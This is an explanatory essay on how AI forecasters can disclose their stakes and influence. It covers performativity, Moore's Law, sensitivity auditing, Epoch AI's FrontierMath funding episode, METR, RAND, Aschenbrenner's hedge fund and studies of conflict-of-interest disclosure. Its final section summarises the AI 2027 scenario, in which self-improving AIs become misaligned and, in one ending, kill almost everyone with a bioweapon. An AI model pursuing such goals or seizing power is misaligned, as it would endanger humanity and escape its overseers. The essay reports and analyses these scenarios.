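# How AI forecasters can account for their own stakes, influence and disagreements

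## What critics of hype and performativity ask of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and how they will affect the economy and society. Governments, investors and AI companies use them to plan. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but AGI roughly means AI that does most intellectual or economically valuable work at human level or above. Forecasters call an estimate of when such a milestone will arrive a timeline, and usually express it as a probability distribution over dates.

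Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how technology and society shape each other, argue that AI forecasts can help bring about or prevent what they predict by attracting money and talent and setting expectations. These scholars call this effect performativity. Forecasters who accept the argument can keep publishing numbers while adopting reflexive practices, which are routines for examining and stating their own position, interests and influence.

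### Where the numbers come from

Most quantitative AI forecasts come from one of four methods. One is the survey, in which researchers ask many experts the same questions and report a median, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The full automation of labour sounds much like the same milestone, but its median was 2116, 69 years later.

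Forecasters who extrapolate trends fit a curve to past measurements and extend it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. In early 2025 METR estimated that this horizon was doubling about every seven months, a trend that is easy to extend.

To build a timeline model, a modeller estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need and how fast hardware, spending and algorithms will improve, then calculates a distribution of arrival dates from these assumptions. Sarma and colleagues found central estimates in the 2030s among such models. They also point out that some inputs, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, are uncertain by orders of magnitude.

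The fourth method is the forecasting panel, a standing group that answers questions whose outcomes can be checked by a set date. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, for example, collects answers from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

### How a prediction can change its own outcome

The worry about influence is much older than AI. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) traces it to the logician John Venn, who noted in 1866 that publishing observations about human conduct may alter that conduct. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false description of a situation that provokes new behaviour, which then makes the description true. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses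 the standard example of a bank run, in which customers come to believe that a sound bank will fail and withdraw their money, causing it to fail. A forecast can also be self-defeating if publishing it makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when a warning leads people to take precautions.

As King and Mertens describe the process, a published prediction has an effect only if somebody treats it as credible and acts on it. That credibility need not come from evidence. It can come from the predictor's reputation, from the fact that others already rely on the prediction, or simply from its being the only one available. In their example of predictive policing, software marks a district as a future crime hotspot, the police send extra patrols, and the patrols record more crime there than they otherwise would have. The prediction comes true, so no error signal prompts anyone to look for the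 mistake. A good track record therefore can't rule out that a forecast produced its own success.

Harro van Lente and, later, Mads Borup and colleagues applied this thinking to new technologies, in research known as the sociology of expectations. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) summarises the mechanism: promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise easier to keep.

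Moore's Law is the best-known case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, projected that the number of components on a chip would double every year. A decade later, when he was at Intel, he revised this to every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page. The projection began as trend extrapolation, but the way the industry works changed its role. Chipmaking has many interdependent steps, and different firms supply the tools and materials for each. A change to one step requires changes to others, which firms must plan years ahead without fully seeing one another's plans. The historian Cyrus Mody argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that they needed a common target and that Moore's Law supplied one.

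In the 1990s the semiconductor industry put the target set by Moore's law in writing. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) recounts how hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government drew up the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. An international roadmap followed. After that, even a firm that doubted the law had reason to keep pace with it, since its suppliers and rivals would. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as saying that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

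Moore also had a stake in how people received the forecast. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, describes the law as a tool for selling chips and beating competitors. Intel could keep to the schedule only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment, so Moore and close associates promoted the law heavily and set up the roadmaps themselves. In Lécuyer's account, this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

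It is harder to say how much of the doubling the forecast caused, because there is no chip industry that developed without Moore's Law to compare against. Mody mentions the writer Kevin Kelly's rival view that the materials set the pace and people could do little to change it. Hogan, Laser and Ongweso, the editors of an STS collection on predictions, cite van Lente and Arie Rip's observation that the prophecy came true because people took it up and acted on it, which suggests looking for who acted on it and what they did. The editors warn fellow critics against simply assuming that a prediction is performative, and the same caution should apply to claims about AI.

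### The case against AGI forecasts

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, coined the term "deep hype". Ordinary hype, meaning inflated expectations that attract attention, money or policy, tends to be short-lived because the product arrives or disappoints. Deep hype promises a transformed civilisation at an undefined future date, which nobody can yet check, so it attracts attention and investment for longer. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that "sociotechnical fictions" sustain it. These are scenarios, metaphors and technical documents that make a technology that doesn't yet exist seem intelligible and desirable, and readers fail to recognise them as fiction because they carry the authority of science. The fictions feed the hype, which draws venture capital, and the remaining uncertainty leaves room for more fictions.

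This theoretical paper is based on statements by AGI leaders and does not measure whether any particular statement affected an investment. Its doubts about whether AGI is technically feasible are also less convincing now, given what AI systems have done in 2026. The argument about unverifiable promises holds up better, although it applies much more to a vision of civilisation in 2100 than to a panel question that resolves next December.

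Barkett objects to the way AI leaders present their forecasts as inevitable. The paper compares two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. Barkett finds that both writers disclaim the role of prophet while prophesying, present AGI as the next stage of history, concede risks within an optimistic frame, and imply that their own firms are indispensable. Neither writer mentions futures in which AI development goes more slowly or other institutions lead it. Barkett therefore sets aside whether the projections are accurate and asks what arrangements would let people outside the firms contest them. Two essays are a small sample, and, as Barkett acknowledges, a close reading of them can't show whether readers were persuaded.

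Jedlička objects that people hardly react in scenarios where humans gradually lose control to AI. Feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse. Nobody interprets what is happening, organises against it or changes course, although people have done all of this with earlier technologies. Jedlička also proposes that the expectation of superhuman AI could itself cause a social rupture before any such system exists. That is a conjecture, but even if it is wrong, a scenario that ignores how people will respond to forecasts of AI omits one of the causes of the outcome.

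In RAND's review, published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues largely accept these criticisms. They write that AGI forecasts are "inputs into a complex system that responds to expectations". They say optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent and signal urgency to regulators, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may cut investment or breed complacency. They don't regard this influence as bad in itself, since shared timelines could help people coordinate safety research and regulation, much as the roadmap coordinated chipmakers. But they worry that forecasters and AI companies move in the same social circles and face similar incentives, so their errors may be correlated. They cite Moore's Law as evidence that forecasts can have this kind of influence, but don't estimate the effect of any AGI forecast.

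### Too low and still influential

Reading the critics as asking for lower numbers fits poorly with the record of the last 18 months. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders, along with Todd's own, against what had happened since early 2025. Most had been too low (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The main exception was company leaders, who had been somewhat too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

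| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
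| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | No (most forecasters) | No |

Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, projected much less revenue for the leading company in September 2026 than Anthropic was earning.

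Todd also has a stake, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, which readers complained was hype. But the scoring isn't self-serving, since Todd reports having given a 7% chance, by December 2027, to the mathematical breakthrough that came in September 2026. The misses are not independent, which is a better reason for caution. Todd attributes many of the early ones to a single doubt about whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last. If other forecasters shared that doubt, the table contains something closer to one error than to four. The forecasters were also right about GDP and jobs, where their forecasts were modest.

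Still, the scoring is strong evidence against the claim that AI forecasts are simply exaggerated, though not against the argument about their effects. Suppose a forecast of AGI in 2032 persuades investors to build data centres that bring AGI about in 2029. The forecast would be three years too late and would have helped cause its own error. Or suppose a mathematics funder read the survey median of 2054 and decided that AI could wait. That forecast was decades too late, but it would still have influenced the funder. Accuracy and influence are separate, and a forecaster has to examine both. Shading the numbers down to avoid hype would make the forecasts less honest and would only replace one kind of influence with another.

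### Checklists from other kinds of modelling

People who study models in health, climate and economics have had versions of this argument for decades and have produced tools. The technical starting point is sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller varies the uncertain inputs, ideally all at once, to find which ones drive the spread in the results. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) argues that this isn't enough once a model enters a political dispute. The title compares some modelling to the Latin that elites once used to confuse people. The paper proposes sensitivity auditing, which also examines the model's purpose and framing, and brings in people from outside the discipline, including those whom the resulting policy affects.

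The European Commission is among the bodies that recommend the method. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, set out its seven rules, which carry over to an AGI timeline without much strain:

1. Watch for mathematics used as rhetoric, such as a model far more elaborate than its evidence can support.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including ones the modellers have forgotten they made.
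3. Look for uncertainty that someone has played down, or inflated, to suit a conclusion.
4. Find the assumptions that matter most before a critic does.
5. Publish the code and explain it.
6. Ask whether the model answers the right question, and whose concerns it omits. For AGI this includes which definition the modeller chose.
7. Carry out a proper uncertainty and sensitivity analysis.

A Dutch case shows what the second rule can uncover. The government asked its public health institute, RIVM, to calculate how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead power lines would cause if the statistical association between the two were causal. RIVM estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a country with about 110. Saltelli and colleagues describe how reviewers later identified 35 assumptions behind that figure, not all of them stated in the report, and ranked them in a workshop that included RIVM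 experts. The assumptions that most influenced the result had the weakest support. The most troublesome were already built into the risk estimates that RIVM took from epidemiology. An AGI modeller who takes a figure for the brain's computing capacity from neuroscience inherits assumptions in much the same way.

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, a larger group condensed these lessons into a manifesto in *Nature*, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020). They told modellers to mind their assumptions, their hubris, their framing, the consequences of their numbers and the things they don't know. One of their examples was the projection of 510,000 British deaths if the government took no action. The modellers' own uncertainty analysis varied only one parameter and still gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000, so the single figure suggested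 a precision that the model didn't have. The signatories asked for "full and frank disclosure" and said they were not calling for an end to quantification.

This manifesto is the nearest thing to a ready checklist for AI forecasters. Its seven rules deal well with interests, framing and hidden assumptions. Lo Piano and colleagues recognise that numbers can shape the reality they measure, but none of the rules requires a modeller to estimate how publication will affect the outcome. Their model of good practice is weather forecasting, but AGI forecasters haven't tested millions of predictions against reality, as weather forecasters have, and AGI forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can change the outcome.

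### Four practices and three tests

Put together, the critics' complaints and the auditors' rules point to four practices that are compatible with publishing numbers.

1. Disclosing stakes and audiences. The forecaster states who paid for the work, what the people involved own or hope to gain, who sees the results early and whom the forecast is for. RAND's review does some of this. It describes its funding and says that language models did most of the drafting.
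2. Modelling the forecast's own influence. The forecaster estimates how people will react to publication and, where the mathematics allows, looks for a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct after they have reacted.
3. Publishing several scenarios and the dissent. Readers see more than one possible future, along with the disagreement among the people who made the forecast or reviewed it. This speaks most directly to the complaint about inevitability.
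4. Keeping trend reports apart from advocacy. The forecaster separates what the data show from what anyone should do about it, so that a reader can accept one without the other.

Barkett would probably find the list too modest. Barkett argues that a company's essays about the future help to create its authority to speak about the future at all, which a conflict-of-interest statement doesn't address. Disclosure rules might be enough, on this view, if the essays were only a communication strategy. The objection has force against chief executives but less against a small research group, whose authority depends more on whether outsiders trust its methods.

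Three tests help to settle empirically whether a practice does any good in a particular case. The first is whether an outsider can check it. A published contract passes this test, but a forecaster's assurance that funders had no influence does not. The second is whether the practice changes the forecast or its presentation. If a group consults its critics and then releases the same number with the same headline, the consultation may have been a formality, though the critics may also have been wrong. The third is whether the practice changes what readers conclude. A funding note on a separate web page could pass the first test and still reach almost nobody. This third test requires evidence about readers, such as an experiment that shows people the same forecast with and without the disclosure, or a comparison of how journalists and officials cited a forecast before and after its authors revised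 it.

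## Disclosing funders, clients and investments: Epoch AI after FrontierMath

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that measures and forecasts AI progress. In 2024 it built FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models, with funding from OpenAI. The public learned about the funding only when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Epoch apologised, explained the contract, and now publishes a fairly detailed account of its donors, clients and investments, so outsiders can compare its disclosure practices before and after the episode.

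### How OpenAI's role came out

The test was FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark in Todd's scoring of past forecasts. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved no more than 2% of the problems. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and Epoch kept them unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. Anyone forecasting how soon AI would do research-level mathematics had good reason to watch the scores.

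Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the terms of the deal in January 2025. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for an unfinished set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for that permission before the benchmark's November launch but received it only in time for the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model.

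In that announcement, on 20 December 2024, OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, more than ten times the previous best. The same day, Epoch added a footnote to the fifth version of its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The footnote left out who owned the problems and who had the solutions.

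Many of the mathematicians still didn't know. In January an Epoch contractor complained about this on the web forum LessWrong, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Besiroglu said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch published a fuller account a few days later.

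The contract only partly explains why Epoch stayed silent. Epoch conceded in that account that the agreement didn't stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, as long as it didn't say which one. That would have been enough for a mathematician who objected to working for an AI company to decline. In RAND's review, Sarma and colleagues cite the episode as a failure of independence and write that the facts came out on the day of the o3 announcement. But by Epoch's account, the details of access and ownership took another month to come out.

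It is unclear whether OpenAI's access affected the score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the result accurately, but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Meyer's colleague that OpenAI had staged the presentation to look closer to AGI than it was. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. The gap is weak evidence of cheating, because this was a different model from the one OpenAI had shown in December, OpenAI had probably let the earlier one compute for longer, and the set of problems had changed. But it does show how much readers were missing in December, when only OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark, had tested o3.

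### Donors, clients and shares

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell the public and future contributors about industry sponsorship and data access "from the outset". In late 2026, its *Funders* page listed donations of $70,000 or more, usually with the month and the sum. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest donor. Its nine grants since June 2022 total $47.8 million, of which $22.7 million came in October 2026. All the other gifts with a stated sum total about $2.2 million.

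About 96% of the itemised donations came from Coefficient Giving. Epoch does not state this percentage, although it may be the most informative figure a reader can take from the page. Epoch says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, though a reader who remembers FrontierMath might suppose that it depends mainly on AI companies. On these figures, losing Coefficient Giving would hurt Epoch more than losing all its other listed donors combined.

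Epoch's client list includes AI companies, government bodies and investors, all of which have an interest in AI forecasts. Epoch has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and it worked for OpenAI again in 2026, auditing FrontierMath's data and developing software to check answers to open problems. It has consulted for the European Union's AI Office and the British government. It also advised a unit of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates and researched for Sequoia Capital Global Equities how the results of reinforcement learning, a training method, improve with scale. These entries give dates and short descriptions but not the amounts paid.

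Epoch also invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio, because any gains would give it more money in the futures where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, since rapid AI progress would raise both demand for Epoch's work and the cost of hiring people to do it. But Epoch also gains when investors become more optimistic about AI, and its own charts may contribute to that optimism. One chart is unlikely to move a large chipmaker's share price. A more realistic worry is that people whose employer profits from rapid progress will check evidence of a slowdown a little harder than evidence of a speed-up. How much this matters depends on the size of the holding, and Epoch discloses neither amounts nor company names.

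The size thresholds also make the lists harder to interpret. Epoch says it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000 for simplicity, so a company missing from the list could have had a small contract or none. Donations below $70,000 don't appear at all. Epoch disclosed in a footnote to its January 2025 account that the technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath, but he is not among the listed funders. A reader can't tell whether his payment was too small or Epoch counted it as something else. Thresholds are reasonable for a group with many small supporters, but it would help to publish the total below each one. Epoch could do this in one line without naming anyone.

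Epoch has largely kept its promise in a form that outsiders can check, but timing and editorial independence remain hard to verify. An entry dated "2026" doesn't show whether contributors knew about the sponsor before they started work. Before accepting a partner, Epoch asks whether it will have full control over what it publishes, but readers can't see the answer. Publishing the contract clause on editorial control, which is the one people most want to see after FrontierMath, would settle the second question.

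### Who pays and who acts

A disclosure should list stakes and audiences separately. Payments to Epoch and the shares it holds in companies give it a reason to prefer one answer over another. The people who commission or read its work belong in the disclosure because of what they will do with the answer, even if they pay nothing.

Bridgewater is in both groups. It pays Epoch, which gives Epoch a stake, and it is an audience that could move prices by trading on what it learns. The EU AI Office regulates AI companies, so Epoch's technical estimates for it could affect what those companies have to do, whatever the fee. Epoch makes no policy recommendations, but it says it prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, especially in government, so it chooses clients partly because they will act on its work.

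A list of who pays Epoch doesn't show when each client sees the results. Epoch prefers projects that end in a public release and mentions confidential government consultations as an exception. But seeing a finding two weeks before everyone else could be worth far more to an investment firm than the fee it paid. Epoch could easily state whether paying clients get findings early.

Some of Epoch's donors have their own financial stakes in AI. Epoch lists $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded AI safety work for many years. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. That investment is public knowledge and no sign of improper influence, but a reader has to know about it already or look it up. The same list includes $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs a hedge fund that bets on AI, given in January 2025 for a pilot of a new benchmark. In both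 cases, the donor's name is useful only because a reader can use it to find out what the donor's interests are.

### METR, the AI Futures Project and RAND

METR, the group behind the time-horizon measurements, has dealt with some of the same conflicts by refusing money. According to its "About" page, it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This is stricter than the policy in an older fundraising post on a forum, where METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs, as long as none came from senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR also admitted in that post to being "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

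One of those incentives remains, because AI companies give METR large amounts of free model use, which it needs for evaluations, research and engineering. A lab could damage METR's work by withdrawing that access, much as a donor could by withdrawing a grant. METR acknowledges this but doesn't say how much the access is worth. It names many of its donors without giving amounts, and promises that if it can't remove a conflict, it will disclose it in the affected assessment. Disclosing a conflict there is better than doing so on a separate page, because people reading the result will see it. METR's openness also has limits, since its confidentiality policy sorts information, including information about funding and relationships with labs, into six levels that range from public to restricted within the organisation (METR, 2026).

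The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, discloses less. Its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund that Tallinn largely finances, and from "a major individual donor" whom it doesn't name on its website. On a fundraising page, the AI Futures Project (2025) reported $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors, also unnamed. Readers therefore can't examine the interests of the people who gave about two-thirds of the money reported there.

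The interests of this group's donors matter because the group seeks influence. On its fundraising page, it described about 35 role-playing exercises on AGI, planned sessions for senior officials in Washington, and meetings with members of Congress. It is unusually open about its audience but discloses much less about its largest supporter. Donors can have good reasons for anonymity, such as avoiding a flood of requests. The group could protect the donor's identity and still tell readers whether the person works for an AI company, owns a large share of one or funds lobbying on AI.

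RAND puts its statement at the front of the report. Sarma and colleagues write that RAND initiated the work independently and paid for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts, and they point to a full list of donors on its website. They also thank the people who gave them feedback, including Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts they discuss, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about rapid change. Those names give readers some idea of whose views Sarma and colleagues had to answer. The assurance that donors and clients have no influence over the findings is less informative, because RAND would presumably print it whether or not it was true.

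| Organisation | What it publishes | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Donors with sums, clients, the fact that it owns AI stocks | Contract sums, size of holdings, early access for clients |
| METR | Many donors, a ban on AI company money, use of free tokens | Individual sums, value of the tokens |
| AI Futures Project | Main institutional funder, 2025 totals | Who gave most of the 2025 money |
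| RAND | Funding statement in the report, full donor list elsewhere | Which donors' money paid for this report |

Which approach is better depends on the work. METR's refusal protects best against financial pressure, but METR still needs the labs' models, and a group without wealthy donors might not survive under the same rule. Epoch takes the contracts and asks readers to judge, which works only if it gives them enough information.

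### An essay and a hedge fund

Aschenbrenner's case is harder because he wrote a widely read forecast and then raised a fund to profit from it. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, self-published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay that made him known well beyond AI safety circles (Fortune, 2025). He argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and would require enormous spending on chips, data centres and electricity. The essay advised investors as well as governments, and it became the investment thesis of his fund, also called Situational Awareness (Fortune, 2026).

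In the essay's opening note, Aschenbrenner discloses that he used to work at OpenAI and says the essay rests on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. The note covers his past employer and possible leaks, but not his investment firm. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast the same month, he discussed founding the firm. His biography for a September talk on the essay at Stanford, published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), mentioned that he had recently founded "an investment firm focused on AGI". The first backers were Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, together with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman, who had also paid for the FrontierMath pilot.

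Aschenbrenner didn't hide the firm, and anyone who looked him up would have found it. But someone who was sent the essay by a colleague could read all 165 pages without learning that he would soon manage money based on its argument. He also used the forecast to pitch the fund. One investor told Fortune (2025) that Aschenbrenner had explained choosing a hedge fund over venture capital by saying that AGI would affect the world economy so much that only the most liquid markets could capture it.

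The fund's later holdings show why a single sentence in a biography goes out of date. Large investment managers in the United States must report certain holdings every quarter. According to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), the fund reported $13.68 billion at the end of March 2026. More than 60% of this, $8.46 billion, was the face value of put options, which gain value when share prices fall, on nearly all the major AI chip companies. At the same time, the fund was buying shares in bitcoin miners that were converting their sites to host AI. A large part of the reported portfolio therefore stood to gain if enthusiasm for AI fell, the opposite of what a reader of the essay would naturally have assumed. However, the puts may have served to protect other AI investments that the filing didn't show.

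By July the fund managed well over $20 billion, and other investors were following its trades. Then AI shares fell. In *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) report that the fund had borrowed heavily to increase its bets on companies such as the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk. When its lenders demanded more cash, it sold most of its stocks to the investment firm Citadel. Zhang (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal on the Chinese-language financial site Wallstreetcn, puts the fund's July loss at about 67%. The fund also agreed to sell its stake in Anthropic for $3.5 billion, then backed out.

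Situational Awareness was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). By November, after Anthropic went public, the fund had about 70% of its portfolio in public stocks and 30% in private companies. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports that Aschenbrenner was considering trading with borrowed money again.

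The official filings are a poor substitute for the author's own disclosure. They can arrive 45 days after the quarter ends, and they leave out private stakes, such as the one in Anthropic, and most shares listed abroad, such as SK Hynix. In November, Beren warned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (2026) that the drop might not be a real retreat. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026) described the fund as rebuilding its AI positions. Both can be right, since the fund had sold most of its stocks in July and then started buying.

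One argument for welcoming forecasters who bet on their forecasts is that, unlike most pundits, they lose money when they are wrong. But share prices are a noisy measure of whether a forecast about AI capabilities is right. The fund's worst month, for example, came shortly before the mathematical breakthrough of September 2026. Neither the July loss nor the earlier gains are much evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2027.

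Full disclosure of trades would also have drawbacks. Zhang reports that Aschenbrenner blamed part of the July loss on traders who had bet against the fund's known positions, and compared the episode to a bank run, the textbook example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, but requiring a manager to list every position in real time would help rivals trade against him. Readers of a forecast would need to know only whether its author gains or loses if AI shares rise, and roughly how large his exposure is compared with his other income.

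### What disclosure does to advisers and readers

The usual argument for disclosure is that it lets readers correct for bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Participants acting as estimators saw six jars briefly from a distance, guessed how much money each held and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could study the jars up close, knew that each contained between $10 and $30, and suggested a figure to the estimators. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the experimenters told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

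| Advisers earned more for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Conflicted advisers exaggerated, as expected, and they exaggerated by a further $4 when the estimators knew about the conflict. Estimators who knew guessed about $6 below the advice on average, compared with a little over $3 for those who didn't know. The additional discount of $2.67 wasn't enough to offset the additional $4, and the estimators earned less with disclosure than without it.

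Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers who expect readers to discount their advice exaggerate it to compensate. They may also feel that misleading a reader is more acceptable once the reader has been warned. The first explanation applies easily to AI forecasting. A company executive who assumes that everyone adds five years to executives' timelines has a reason to name an earlier date.

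The advisers in the coin-jar study, though, were anonymous and had no reputation to lose. Epoch's staff sign their work and hope that the same readers will return, and anyone can compare their numbers with later results. Sah (2019) found in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* that disclosure could make advice less biased when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. AI forecasting has some norms of this kind, such as publishing code and scoring old predictions, but no professional body to enforce them.

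Having to disclose a conflict of interest can also discourage people from accepting it. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers were more likely to turn down a conflicting incentive if they would have to disclose it. This is probably the most relevant result for research groups, which, unlike the advisers with the coin jars, can usually refuse a contract. If Epoch had known in early 2024 that it would have to announce OpenAI's ownership at launch, it would have had a strong reason to negotiate different terms or find another funder. METR's stricter rule on donations has the same effect, although its published policies don't show that disclosure prompted the change.

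Evidence about how funding disclosures affect readers of written research comes mainly from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary listed a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder. The 269 doctors who replied trusted industry-funded trials less, and their odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high as when the NIH had funded the trial.

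These doctors marked down rigorous trials about as much as sloppy ones when the sponsor was named. If readers of forecasts react the same way, a bare "funded by OpenAI" would reduce their trust in careful and rigged benchmarks alike, which would give honest groups a reason not to disclose their funding.

Disclosure can also have no detectable effect on readers. In a trial at a medical journal, John and colleagues (2019, *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*) gave some reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and withheld them from others. The statements made no detectable difference to how reviewers rated the papers. Reviewers may have thought they could judge the methods directly, or may not have known what to do with the information. Together with the study of doctors, this suggests that the wording of a disclosure matters. If it only names the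 interest, readers must either discount the result by default or ignore the disclosure. They also need to know how the interest could have affected the particular number they are reading.

### What to put beside the number

A useful disclosure line therefore has to be short, sit next to the forecast and connect the interest to the result. It would contain:

- who paid for this piece of work, with the sum or a range, and what share of the group's income that is;
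- who owns the data, who saw the answers and who could delay or block publication;
- whether the authors or their employer gain if AI shares rise or fall, and roughly how much;
- who commissioned the work or saw it early, and what decision they were making;
- what someone without the same stake has checked, and what nobody has checked yet.

A general funding page can hold the details, as Epoch's does, and the disclosure line can carry a date so readers know when to look for changes. Groups that can't name a donor can still describe the donor's interests. A statement of "no conflicts" is useful only if the group also says what it counts as a conflict.

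Two sentences on the first page of *Situational Awareness* would have been enough disclosure: "The author is founding an investment firm that will bet on the developments forecast here. Its positions will change and may not match the essay." For FrontierMath in December 2024, a disclosure could have read: "OpenAI paid for this benchmark, owns its problems and had most of the solutions when it tested o3. Epoch has not yet checked the score."

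## Keeping a prediction apart from a recommendation: AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project wants officials to act on its forecasts, so readers need to know which of its statements are predictions and which are recommendations. The group has tried to keep the two apart by publishing them separately. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, which it labelled a prediction, and in July 2026 it released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it labelled a recommendation.

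### The scenario and its disclaimers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about how AI could overtake humans at every mental task within three years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's drafts to make them more engaging. The team drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

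In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its AI research. In early 2027 its systems are close to automating all of its coding, and China steals one of them. Over the rest of the year the AIs improve themselves until they approach superintelligence, which means being far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. They also turn out to be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Someone leaks a memo about the warning signs, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to slow down.

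The reader can then choose between two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design, which works, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

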